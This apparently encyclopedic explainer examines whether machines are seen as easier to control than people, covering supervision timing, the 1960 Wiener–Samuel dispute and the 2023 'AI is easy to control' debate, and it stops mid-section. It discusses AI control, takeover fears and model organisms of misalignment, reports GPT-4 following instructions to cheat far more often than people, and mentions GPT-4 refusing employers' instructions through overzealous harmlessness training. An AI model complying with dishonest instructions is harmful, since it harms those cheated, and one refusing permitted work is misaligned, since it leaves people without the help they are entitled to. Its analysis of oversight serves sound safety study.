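# Are machines seen as easier to control than people, and how does that belief shape judgements of automation risk?

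## What it means to control a machine or a person

Controllability is the extent to which someone can get an agent, human or machine, to do what they want, notice when it does not, and correct it in time. It matters whenever someone hands a task or decision to a delegate, which can be a human or a machine. A broker, for example, can hire a clerk or install a program to enter orders, and is responsible for the mistakes of either. Many people, including engineers, have believed that the program is the safer delegate because a machine stays under its maker's control in a way that a human worker does not. People who believe this may see less danger in automation than in a workforce with the same powers, and the belief may matter most where machines learn their rules from data.

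"Control" means somewhat different things in different fields, which causes a good deal of confusion. Control engineers work out how to keep a process within set limits. Psychologists study how much control people believe they have over events. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, look at how pilots and plant operators supervise automatic equipment.

### The four parts of control

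Engineers define control fairly precisely. The international technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024) defines it as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and taking corrective action when they differ. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) says that any controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013) argue for nearly the same requirements (a system model, observability, controllability and a preference function) as the basis of safety management, where what is controlled includes people and organisations.

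Once someone has a goal and delegates the task, controlling the delegate means getting it to accept an instruction, predicting what it will do, noticing when it departs from the instruction, and correcting it before the departure does harm. A clerk and a program differ on all four, and not always in the direction people would expect.

Machines look most controllable when it comes to accepting orders. A clerk can refuse an order, forget it, haggle over it or carry it out badly when tired, while a working program does none of these things. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference for one kind of order. In the study, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf, with higher reports earning more money. The researchers gave these instructions to language models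 and to 975 other people, whom they rewarded for complying. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release of the same title, people and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions over 96% of the time, but people followed instructions to cheat fully in only 42% of cases, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a second task, about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% for people and 61% for GPT-4. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors may behave differently.

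A machine or person is always controllable by someone in particular, and being easier to control does not necessarily make either one safer. A clerk who refuses to falsify a report is less controllable for the employer who asks for it, but other people are better off as a result. Accepting an instruction also does not guarantee that it will be carried out as intended. A clerk told to reduce the number of open complaints by Friday will almost certainly not delete them, but a program given only the number to work with might.

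Controlling a machine or a person requires predicting what it will do. People predict a clerk's behaviour from long experience with other people, and although these predictions are imprecise, most of the errors are of a familiar kind. A conventional program behaves far more repeatably, but its maker may still fail to foresee what it will do in a situation that nobody tried. Leveson distinguishes reliability, which engineers can measure in a single component, from safety, which exists only in the context of a whole system. A component can do exactly what its specification requires and still be involved in an accident. Leveson argues that software makes such accidents harder to guard against because it removes the physical limits that used to keep designs simple enough to think through.

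A false picture of the process is dangerous whether the controller is a person or a machine. In one of Leveson's examples, the Mars Polar Lander's software registered sensor noise as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines while the spacecraft was still in flight. In another, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring, wrongly believing that the car deck doors were shut.

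Colleagues can notice that a clerk is in trouble from signs the clerk gives without meaning to, such as a question, a hesitation or a visible pile of paper. A program can keep a more complete log than any clerk could, but a supervisor (the person who watches an automated system and steps in when it fails) mostly sees what the designers chose to display. Leveson traces this to changes in how equipment was controlled. Operators who stood beside mechanical equipment could hear it and feel its vibration and heat. Electrical and then computer controls moved them further away, so designers had to decide in advance what operators would need to know. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators saw a signal that a valve had moved as commanded when it had not, because the circuit registered the electrical command and did not measure the valve's position.

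Even a good display helps only if someone is watching it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews research which found that people cannot keep up efficient attention over hours of monitoring. It also reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of an error. A machine's errors are therefore harder to catch when they are rare.

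Machines again seem easier to correct than people. A program may have an off switch, and one repair can be applied to every copy. An employer has to persuade or retrain a clerk, who may then repeat the mistake. ISO/IEC use the term "out of control state" only for an unsafe state in which a system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for instance because communication has broken down. But a program that can still receive and execute instructions can also do great damage if nobody sends the right one soon enough.

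### The timing condition

Leveson distinguishes two ways of guarding against a hazard. A passive control protects by being there, like the old railway signal whose weighted arm dropped to "stop" if its cable broke. An active control has to detect the hazard, measure it, diagnose it and respond, and all of these steps must finish before the loss occurs. For a supervisor the requirement comes to this:

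time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

If the left side is longer, the correction comes too late, no matter how obedient the delegate is. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a version of this point about fast machines in 1960. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Leveson's method list a potentially safe command that comes too early or too late as a separate type of unsafe control action.

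Suppose a supervisor needs three minutes to notice, understand and stop an error (the figures here are invented). In that time, a clerk who sends one wrong order a minute sends 3, while a program that sends 50 a second sends 9,000. To limit the program to 3 wrong orders, the supervisor would have to stop it within 0.06 seconds. Yet the program may be easier to control than the clerk in every other way. It started when told to, logged each order and would have stopped on command, so by the ISO/IEC definition it was never out of control.

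Real processes add their own delays. Leveson names the dead time before a device responds to a command, the slowness of the process itself, and the gaps between sensor readings. If the broker's error report comes once an hour, three minutes is unrealistic. ISO/IEC write that a transfer of control should ideally happen within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. What counts as a reasonable time must depend on how fast the process can do harm.

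Machines are not always harder to control than people. A thermostat acts slowly, while a clerk with authority to wire money can do all the harm in a single transfer. Automatic limits can also remove the need for a person to react in time. For example, software that blocks an account after 100 orders caps the loss at 100 orders, even if nobody is watching. But somebody has to foresee the need for the limit and set it correctly, and an active safeguard like this can itself fail. A slow process also does not help a supervisor who fails to notice the problem. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and then ran aground.

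### Programs that learn

So far, "program" has meant a fixed program, whose rules its makers wrote. Learning automation follows rules that it has adjusted from data or experience. Its makers choose the data, the learning procedure and the measure of success, and the rules result from those choices.

In the die-roll task, Köbis and colleagues had participants instruct a machine in one of three ways. Some participants wrote a rule for each of the six outcomes ("if the die shows 2, report this number"). Others picked one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. They saw only part of each set, because the researchers wanted to mimic programmers, who rarely inspect all their data. A third group turned a dial with seven settings between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only the participants who wrote rules specified the machine's behaviour directly, while the others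 had to predict what behaviour would follow from their choice.

Learning therefore mainly makes a machine's behaviour harder to predict, which in turn makes its errors harder to notice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a medical system that is usually reliable but meets a case unlike those in its training data. The system may confidently and wrongly predict a low risk of cancer, and a busy clinician has no obvious reason to question it. A clerk faced with an unfamiliar case would quite possibly ask someone for help.

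Some learning systems stop learning before release, so their rules stay fixed even though nobody wrote them. Others keep adjusting in use, so a test passed in March may no longer describe the system in June. ISO/IEC give separate controllability requirements for these continuous learning systems, and note more generally that some characteristics of AI systems make their behaviour less predictable. A human clerk also learns on the job, in ways the employer neither specified nor fully sees. A learning program therefore loses some of the advantage in predictability that a fixed program has over a person, but it keeps its speed.

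### Real control, apparent control and the feeling of control

The discussion above treats controllability as a fact about an agent and whoever directs it. Perceived controllability is how controllable the agent seems to the person judging it, rightly or wrongly. Both differ from personal control, which is a person's belief that their own actions can change an outcome.

Psychologists have struggled with such distinctions for decades. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, analysed more than 100 control terms and drew two sets of distinctions among them. The first is between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. The second is between the agents, means and ends of control, which lets researchers ask who is supposed to be in control.

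A woman whose insurer uses a program to decide her claim may be sure that the program does precisely what the insurer wants, which is high perceived controllability. She may also feel that nothing she does will change the decision, which is low personal control. The insurer may be unable to predict what the program will do with an unusual claim like hers, in which case its actual controllability is low, whatever she thinks. If asked in a survey whether she feels in control of how companies use AI, she will say no, but that answer does not show whether she thinks machines are harder to control than clerks.

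### Trust, reliance and lapses of supervision

Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision when it is impractical to observe a delegate directly. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition covers both human and automated agents. Reliance is the behaviour of using or following the agent. An operator may trust an automatic system but not rely on it because there is no time to engage it. Lee and See use the term overtrust for trust that exceeds what the system can do.

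The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman offer a rival definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects the two definitions by proposing that a person weighs the attitude of trust and the perceived risk, then forms an intention to rely or not. On this model, someone might use a machine more because they trust it more or because they see less danger in it, and no one could tell which from a record of use alone.

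Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, which can mean following bad advice or missing what the system did not flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which the automated cue becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Complacency is too little monitoring of an automated system, usually one that has worked well so far. Researchers often add that the insufficient monitoring must lead to a failure of performance, a condition that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* includes in its working definition. This condition makes complacency easier to measure, but it excludes supervisors who stopped monitoring when no failure followed.

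Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, note that researchers had typically treated complacency and bias separately, and they offer a single model of both based on attention. These terms were developed for cockpits and control rooms, but *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* applies them to language models, on the grounds that a fluent recommendation reduces the effort a surgeon puts into thinking of an alternative.

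### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Whether people believe machines are easier to control than people is a separate question from whether that belief changes their risk judgements. A risk judgement is an estimate of how likely and how bad a harm is, and it can be expressed as a rating, a probability, a hazard class or a choice. Someone who thinks a program is perfectly obedient might fear it more for that reason if they distrust its owner.

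Published arguments can show that the belief exists and why its holders hold it, but they show little about how common it is, because people who publish arguments are not a representative sample of other people. Engineering practice, such as standards, design rules and hazard classes, shows what organisations were prepared to act on, whatever their members privately thought. Surveys can estimate how widespread the belief is if they ask how controllable the machine or person is, rather than how much control respondents feel they have. If a survey finds that people who think machines are controllable also worry less, that finding does not show which came first, or whether something else explains both.

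Experiments can provide better evidence about cause, because a researcher can vary how controllable an agent seems and measure how judged risk changes. However, they usually involve invented scenarios and small stakes. Accidents and deployed systems mostly provide evidence about actual controllability. They can show whether a belief in control was correct in a given case, but failures are overrepresented in the record because people seldom report problems that were corrected in time.

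## The 1960 dispute between Wiener and Samuel

The belief that a machine cannot escape its maker's control is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the British mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers, writing that it had no pretensions to originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

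Later writers have taken Lovelace to mean that the engine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do, though she did not write "only". Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that the word's absence left some room for machine originality, but he added it himself elsewhere in the same essay. Mark Halpern, who recounts this in The American Scholar and thinks Lovelace was right, reads her sentence as making two claims, that a computer can do everything we know how to instruct it to do and that it can do nothing else.

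Lovelace was writing about originality. She did not claim that the engine would be safe, or that its operator could always stop it in time. Those conclusions go beyond what she wrote, but according to Norbert Wiener, many people had drawn them by 1960.

### The belief as Wiener described it

Wiener taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a *Science* article adapted from a lecture, describes an attitude he ascribed to "the man in the street". People assume that a machine cannot be original, and often say that nothing can come out of it that nobody put in. They take this to mean that a machine made by people must stay subject to them, so that they can interfere with it or change its policy at any time. Wiener wrote that many people had "pooh-poohed the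 dangers of machine techniques" on this basis, and had flatly contradicted the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

Wiener's passage is one of the earliest clear statements of the belief and its effect on risk judgement. He argues that people see little danger in machines because they think machines are controllable.

The weakest step in the reasoning that Wiener described is the inference that people can interfere with a machine because its behaviour originates with them. Everything a bullet does comes from the person who fired it, yet that person cannot call it back. Someone could therefore agree entirely with Lovelace and still deny that machines stay open to interference. Wiener attacked both the premise and the inference, and his arguments against the inference are better.

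### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener conceded that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But that understanding may come only after the machine has finished its task, or even generations afterwards. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than people, because it only has to work faster than they do, which is the timing problem described earlier. Wiener argued that to ward off disaster, people's understanding of their machines has to develop in step with the machines' performance.

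He also argued that a power to intervene is useless to someone who does not know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand up because the brain does not receive information about the body's position. A supervisor with a working off switch can be in much the same state. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is not especially fast, and the owner could have closed it on any day of those six months, but lacked the information to know that it was necessary.

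Wiener also worried that a machine's owner could ask for the wrong thing. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to fire weapons in a nuclear war. Their makers could not train them on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for winning did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He accepted that a machine's purpose comes from people, and this was part of what alarmed him.

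### How the checkers program learned

Wiener disputed the claim that machines cannot be original, citing as evidence a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that the program could learn to play a better game than its author after 8 or 10 hours of machine play.

The program looked several moves ahead and gave a score to each board position that it reached. It then worked backwards to the present move, on the assumption that it would always choose the highest score available and its opponent the lowest. The score was a weighted sum:

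score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Samuel supplied a list of features, which were properties of the board that might matter, and described the list as redundant and incomplete. He left the program to find a weight for each feature. The weight set how much the feature counted and whether it counted for or against the position.

Changing a program's weights can change the move it chooses. In *God and Golem, Inc*, which he finished in 1963, Wiener illustrated this kind of learning with three features: command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. He supposed that their relative importance might be 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. To take invented board values, suppose move A leads to a board with values of 1, 2 and 3 on these features, and move B leads to values of 2, 1 and 1. If the program multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, it chooses A under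 9:4:4 (29 to 26) and B under 10:3:2 (25 to 22).

| Weights for command, mobility and pieces | Score of move A | Score of move B | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 4 | 29 | 26 | A |
| 10, 3, 2 | 22 | 25 | B |

Samuel's program could change its weights without anyone rewriting it. In one procedure, two versions of the program played each other. One adjusted its weights after every move, while the other kept the same weights for a whole game. If the adjusting version won, the other copied its weights. Otherwise, the adjusting version received a random change and the two played again. Samuel also had the program study published games and shift its weights towards the moves that good players had made. A separate procedure, rote learning, stored board positions with their scores so that the program could in effect look further ahead.

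Wiener put the learning time at 10 to 20 hours and concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who make them. Samuel's defeats do not show this, because he could have switched off the computer during any game he was losing. Wiener also argued in *God and Golem* that Samuel would have had no difficulty winning if he had foreseen all of the program's habits. That does not follow either, since the designer of a calculator knows exactly what it will do and still cannot multiply as fast. Samuel made roughly this reply in an interview with *Fortune*. According to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), he insisted that the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no technique unknown to people.

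The weights are better evidence for Wiener than the defeats are. Samuel chose the features and wrote the learning procedure, but he did not know which weights it would produce. This cast doubt on his ability to predict the program but not on his ability to correct it, and a person needs both to control a delegate.

The program was also never as strong as its reputation suggested. Wiener recorded that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again after a little instruction and practice. Burck, however, wrote a year later that the program consistently beat Samuel. Its single win against Robert Nealey in a publicised 1962 match was a historic event, but the accomplishment became exaggerated over time, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Even after replacing the weighted sum with a more elaborate scheme, Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine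 Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program could not outplay masters.

### The comparison with a slave

Wiener's most direct comparison between machines and people concerned slavery. A slave owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help but also subservient, and Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. In his view, as machines come to operate at a higher psychological level, the dominance by machines that Butler foresaw comes nearer. If Wiener was right, any advantage in obedience that a machine has over a human worker shrinks as the machine becomes more capable.

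Wiener's comparison of machines to Greek slaves is incomplete, because a slave had interests that differed from his master's and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any. But the comparison can also be read as a point about dependence. A master who relies on a slave's judgement may end up doing what the slave advises, whatever the slave wants, and a person could come to depend on a machine in the same way even if the machine has no will.

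This reading fits what Wiener told a reporter in February 1964, the month before he died. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness". He said some people were so "bamboozled by the word 'machine'" that they did not realise what they could and could not leave to machines. He called talk of robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". If machines did get the better of people who were not smart enough to manage them, he would call it suicide, not assassination. On this account, how controllable a machine is depends partly on how the people in charge of it behave, so a false belief that it is under control whatever they do would cause harm by making them less careful.

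### Samuel's refutation

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960, a little over four months after Wiener's article. He wrote that "A machine is not a genie", in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will and, apart from an occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. Samuel, whose own work was Wiener's main example, was endorsing in almost the same words the belief that Wiener had ascribed to the man in the street.

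Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either specified in advance by the programmer or derived from those by rules that the programmer also specified. His checkers program might seem to want to trap an opponent's piece, but Samuel had made winning its goal, and a procedure he wrote had adjusted its weights to favour the trap. Learning adds a step to the derivation, but the behaviour still traces back to the programmer.

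Samuel also thought that machines would stay under human control even if they learned more. He told Burck that people would write programs that modify their own rules, programs that modify how they modify them, and programs that instruct one machine to design another. But he held that a machine could do none of this until someone had shown it how, which would first require people to understand more than they did. As the originator, he said, man would "necessarily be on top".

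Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He therefore saw a machine as a different kind of delegate from a person. A clerk may put his own purposes before his employer's, but a program has no purposes of its own. On this view, the comparison with slavery fails, at least where it depends on the slave wanting something his master does not.

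Some of Samuel's colleagues accepted the second option. The artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, argued that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, because genes program a person at birth and experience continues the programming. If they were right, machines and people do not differ in where their purposes come from, although machines might still be easier to control for some practical reason.

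Samuel's remark about genies answers only part of what Wiener had written. Wiener had retold several stories about magic. In one, from the *Arabian Nights*, a genie with a will of his own has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him. But the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" has no will that matters to the story, and it nearly drowns the boy by fetching water as he ordered. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's point was that magic in such tales carries out requests literally. A machine with no will can do the same, so Samuel's premise does not rule out this kind of disaster and may even help to explain it.

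### Samuel's later views

Two years after the exchange, Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called his field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and predicted that it would reduce technological unemployment. In 1964 he acknowledged one apparent exception, that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain and that it might act independently of them. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night, because so little was known about how the brain is connected. He said the odds would improve only as people came to understand thinking better, and that this understanding would also make them better able to control a mechanical brain.

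This exception makes control depend on understanding. In 1962 Samuel described two approaches to artificial intelligence. One aimed to understand completely the intellectual processes involved, and the other tried to duplicate the brain's assumed behaviour by studying randomly connected networks. His assurances fit machines built by the first approach much better than those built by the second. Engineers have built today's large neural networks, which are not copies of a brain, without anything like the complete understanding he had in mind.

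Samuel still held his view in 1981. The mathematician P. R. Masani had asked him to comment on Wiener's 1952 paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. In the drafts that survive with his reply, Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's later writings, naming the 1960 article. He saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in those later writings. He wrote in one draft that people who followed Wiener's later thinking did science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

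The drafts also suggest that Samuel did not need the weakness of machines as a reason for his confidence. He quotes Wiener as writing in 1952 that machines were far less complex than living organisms, and that their dangers were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel granted that the gap in complexity had narrowed a great deal by 1981 and expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them, but he called Wiener's conclusion about the dangers "still valid".

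The quotation also shows that Wiener's view was once closer to Samuel's than their 1960 exchange suggests. Eight years before his warning, he too denied that the danger lay in a machine with a will of its own. Learning machines may be part of the reason he changed his view, since much of the argument in his 1960 article depends on them.

### What they disagreed about

Despite their tone, Wiener and Samuel both accepted that Samuel's program had beaten him and that people supply a machine's purposes. Much of their quarrel came from meaning different things by control. Samuel was concerned with whose intentions a machine carries out, and Wiener with whether anyone could foresee what it would do, tell that it was going wrong, and stop it before the damage was done. A machine can be under its programmer's control in Samuel's sense and still fail all of Wiener's tests, as the bottle factory does.

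The American Scholar essay shows how one person can hold both positions. Halpern calls fears of robots "getting away from us" baseless, because a computer does only what its program causes it to do. He also grants that a designer who adds enough layers of processing may be unable to foresee what the system will do, and that its actions may horrify the programmer. With a missile defence system, he says, no user could correct the designers' mistakes at the moment of use, so people would live or die by the designers' decisions. Halpern treats this as a question about which human made the decision, whereas Wiener would have counted it as a loss of control.

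Wiener and Samuel also had a factual disagreement about whether understanding comes before or after capability. Samuel thought that people could not build a more capable machine without first understanding more. Wiener thought that automatic programming leaves designers and operators without "an effective understanding" of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

The later history of the checkers program partly supports both Wiener and Samuel. In a retrospective draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), Samuel wrote that the limitations of his first learning scheme had become apparent only slowly. He had expected its replacement to remedy the main defects, but even players below master level found its weak points and led the program into lines where it did very badly. Samuel had written every rule by which the program learned,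 yet he discovered its faults only after people had played against it. As Wiener had said it would, understanding came late. But the program surprised Samuel by being weaker than he had hoped, which does not support the idea that learning machines were on their way to dominating anyone. Because the program only played a board game, Samuel could also study his mistakes for years without causing harm, which might not be possible with a factory or a weapons system.

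Someone could accept all of Samuel's argument about will and still worry that people cannot react to machines in time. Burck's article reports that two other writers, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, feared that military computers would react too quickly for the people nominally making the judgements. Burck replied that military and computer experts were already studying the problem, and that the warnings themselves were evidence that people would probably heed them.

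### What the exchange shows about the belief

Wiener named nobody who held the belief and did not say how many people did. He was describing opponents, and so had some reason to oversimplify their view. Samuel's reply is better evidence that people held the belief, because he held it himself. It also shows that the belief was not confined to people with the "imperfect understanding" of modern machines that Wiener had ascribed to the public, since Samuel knew the machine in question better than anyone.

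Samuel connects the belief with a low estimate of danger, since he gives machines' lack of a will as a reason for dismissing Wiener's fears. But this reason may not be what produced his judgement. He worked for a company that sold computers, and he may have found the fears implausible before he had an argument against them. He held the same view at Stanford two decades later, which counts somewhat against a purely commercial explanation but does not establish that the belief came first.

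Not everyone who thought of computers as limited and obedient found them reassuring. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Burck also quotes, said that if machines really thought as men do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men. He worried about them because they did not think that way. He pointed out that people expect a human decision maker to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances, while a computer can deal only with situations its programmer anticipated. Neisser and Samuel both thought that machines lacked human motives, but they drew opposite conclusions about using them for important decisions.

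This evidence does not show how common the belief was in the 1960s. Burck placed Samuel near the centre of opinion among artificial intelligence researchers, but he also wrote that they disagreed "widely and acrimoniously". His classification was a journalist's impression of a small field. The only evidence of what the public believed is Wiener's own assertion.

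## The argument that AI is easier to control than people

Some people still hold Samuel's view that machines stay under control because they have no will. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay published by his venture capital firm a16z, describes AI as a computer program "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology." Quintin Pope, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, reached a similarly reassuring conclusion on different grounds in an essay for the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, a September 2023 online debate about whether to slow AI development. He compared the methods people have for controlling AIs with those they have for controlling each other, and concluded that AIs would probably be much easier to control. Later that year, he and Nora Belrose, an AI researcher at the research group EleutherAI, set out the technical case in *AI is easy to control*.

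Pope thinks that an AI has wants and values, and that these come almost entirely from its training data. He and Belrose expected future AIs to exhibit emotions and desires that deserve "serious ethical consideration", in a passage that Mikhail Samin quotes in his reply, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*. They argue that developers have far more ways to shape an AI's purposes than an employer has to shape a clerk's. That makes the difference between machines and people a matter of degree, which could shrink or grow as the technology changes.

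### Three means of influence

Pope sorts the ways of controlling an agent into prompting, training and cognitive interventions. Prompting means changing what the agent does by changing what it perceives, and includes offers, threats, arguments and emotional appeals. An employer who wants a clerk to work on Sunday can try all of these, but the clerk will remember the failed attempts and may resent them. A developer controls everything an AI receives, and can try a thousand wordings on it with no record of earlier attempts in its input. Often the developer can also use the model's internal workings to compute the most persuasive wording. Pope adds that nobody faces consequences for lying to an AI or threatening it.

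Steven Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher, questions how much control this gives. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he points out that a person can work out something important about string theory while lying in bed staring into space. If a future AI can do the same, it may reach conclusions that nobody showed it.

Parents, schools and governments train people by changing only a small part of their experience and hoping they learn the right lesson. An AI's developers can choose all of its data, decide exactly what to reward, and then test the result in millions of situations.

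Byrnes thinks this comparison gives parents too much credit. He thinks most children grow up reasonably kind because evolution gave them drives to fit in and care about others, and that nobody yet knows what those drives consist of. He does not say what follows for AI. Samin says that modest rewards are enough to guide a child because it already wants roughly the kinds of things its parents want, but an AI's makers have to supply the equivalent of those drives themselves.

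Cognitive interventions act directly on the agent's processing. Pope's human example is getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable. The law forbids employers to put electrodes in workers' brains to make them more devoted to the job, but developers routinely do the equivalent to AIs.

Most of these methods help a developer get an instruction accepted or correct an error after finding it. Testing also helps with prediction, but none of the three gives a supervisor more time to react. Belrose and Pope partly accept this, allowing that an AI might be less controllable in a strict sense because it thinks faster than people can supervise it. They argue that it would still be easy to give it human values. Their reassurance therefore depends on alignment, or getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. A supervisor who cannot step in quickly enough has to rely on those goals being right,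 much as Wiener said of machines that nobody can interrupt.

### Experiments and rights

Pope also expected methods for controlling AIs to improve faster than methods for controlling people. Researchers can restore an AI to its exact earlier state after each experiment, so one test does not affect the next, and even a large model costs far less to study than human subjects. A controlled AI can also be copied. In Pope's example, this would make it worth spending $50 million to perfectly control one AI, although spending that much to control one person would make little economic sense.

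Safety researchers use these advantages to run experiments that are hard to imagine doing with office workers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes "model organisms", models in which researchers try to produce misaligned behaviour to see which remedies work.

Resetting helps less if the AI keeps learning. Byrnes argued that once such a system has done anything, even read the morning newspaper, it is no longer quite the system the researchers tested. Belrose replied that researchers can test the learning too, by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and watching what happens. Byrnes then said the more relevant comparison was with how a person's values can change over years. Belrose's answer works best for changes that appear during a test of practical length.

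In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that people could probably work out what goes on inside AIs eventually. But he expected researchers to learn from the same work how to make AIs much more capable before they learned how to align them. If so, easy experiments speed up progress on both capability and control, and it is not obvious that control would catch up.

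Pope argues that AIs have no right to refuse to take part in experiments or to sue the people who run them. But people could decide to grant AIs these rights, and Byrnes expected more people to come to think it unethical to build only subservient AIs. Pope and Belrose's own remark about emotions and desires gives that view some support. If AIs do deserve serious ethical consideration, part of their controllability may not last, because it depends on their lack of legal rights.

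*Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a satire on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reverses the comparison by imagining demons who keep human slaves, whom they can copy and beat. One demon is not worried that the slaves will become stronger than their masters, because Nicholas has not tried to escape for months and the demons will beat any copies that show new problems. The demon takes Nicholas's good behaviour as proof that the beatings work, but a slave waiting for a better opportunity to escape would behave the same way.

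### What Pope conceded

Pope's comparison was partly a forecast. He accepted that people have practised controlling one another for thousands of years and have reason to expect other people's values to resemble their own. He thought it plausible that AIs were already about as controllable as people, but also plausible that they were still less controllable and less moral than the median human. He argued only that the gap did not look too wide for control research to close.

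Pope based his claim of parity on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Employers got more value from a remote worker than from GPT-4, but he attributed this mostly to the model's limited abilities. He also observed that GPT-4 worked for OpenAI almost all the time for nothing, which few people would do. This shows how much power OpenAI had over the model, but not how well anyone could foresee its mistakes. In a footnote, Pope mentioned as an exception that GPT-4 sometimes refused an employer's instructions because of overzealous harmlessness training. OpenAI's training could therefore make the model less controllable for the employer using it.

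### Less fear of AI, more fear of its owners

Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which they called a tail risk worth considering. They are open that their estimate is low largely because they believe AI is controllable. Pope's earlier essay draws a much more worrying conclusion from the same belief. If AIs do what their owners want, then governments, companies and rich people will be able to turn money directly into "extremely loyal intelligence". At present, even rich employers have to hire people of roughly ordinary intelligence, who can refuse.

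One of Pope's examples is surveillance. A government that wants to punish dissent needs people to read what its citizens write, and it never has enough of them. Pope thought that GPT-4 was already good enough to do this reading, and that the remaining obstacles were mostly in collecting the messages. He also described a subtler attack, in which someone trains a model to imitate how a particular person learns, searches for a sequence of experiences that changes the model's beliefs, and then arranges those experiences for the real person. He doubted that any existing model imitated people well enough for this. He wrote that societies probably do not recover once they pass a certain level of centralisation.

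Pope thought that some features of AI do not favour the powerful. Running a model costs far less than training it, so a skill that a model has learned can become cheap for everyone. He also thought that regulation does not always centralise power. A pause on all the leading laboratories would let others catch up, but if only half of them had to pause, the other half would pull ahead. His proposals included a right to refuse simulation and limits on governments' use of AI for censorship.

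If Pope had been asked in a survey only how worried he was about "AI risk", his answer would have combined his low estimate of the danger of a machine takeover with his fear of what the machines' owners might do.

### The dispute over "white boxes"

Belrose and Pope call AIs "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes". Both a neural network and a brain depend on a vast number of connections of different strengths. In a network these strengths are numbers, the weights, and a developer can read and change every one of them. Training uses this access through a procedure called gradient descent, which calculates how the network's error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

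new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

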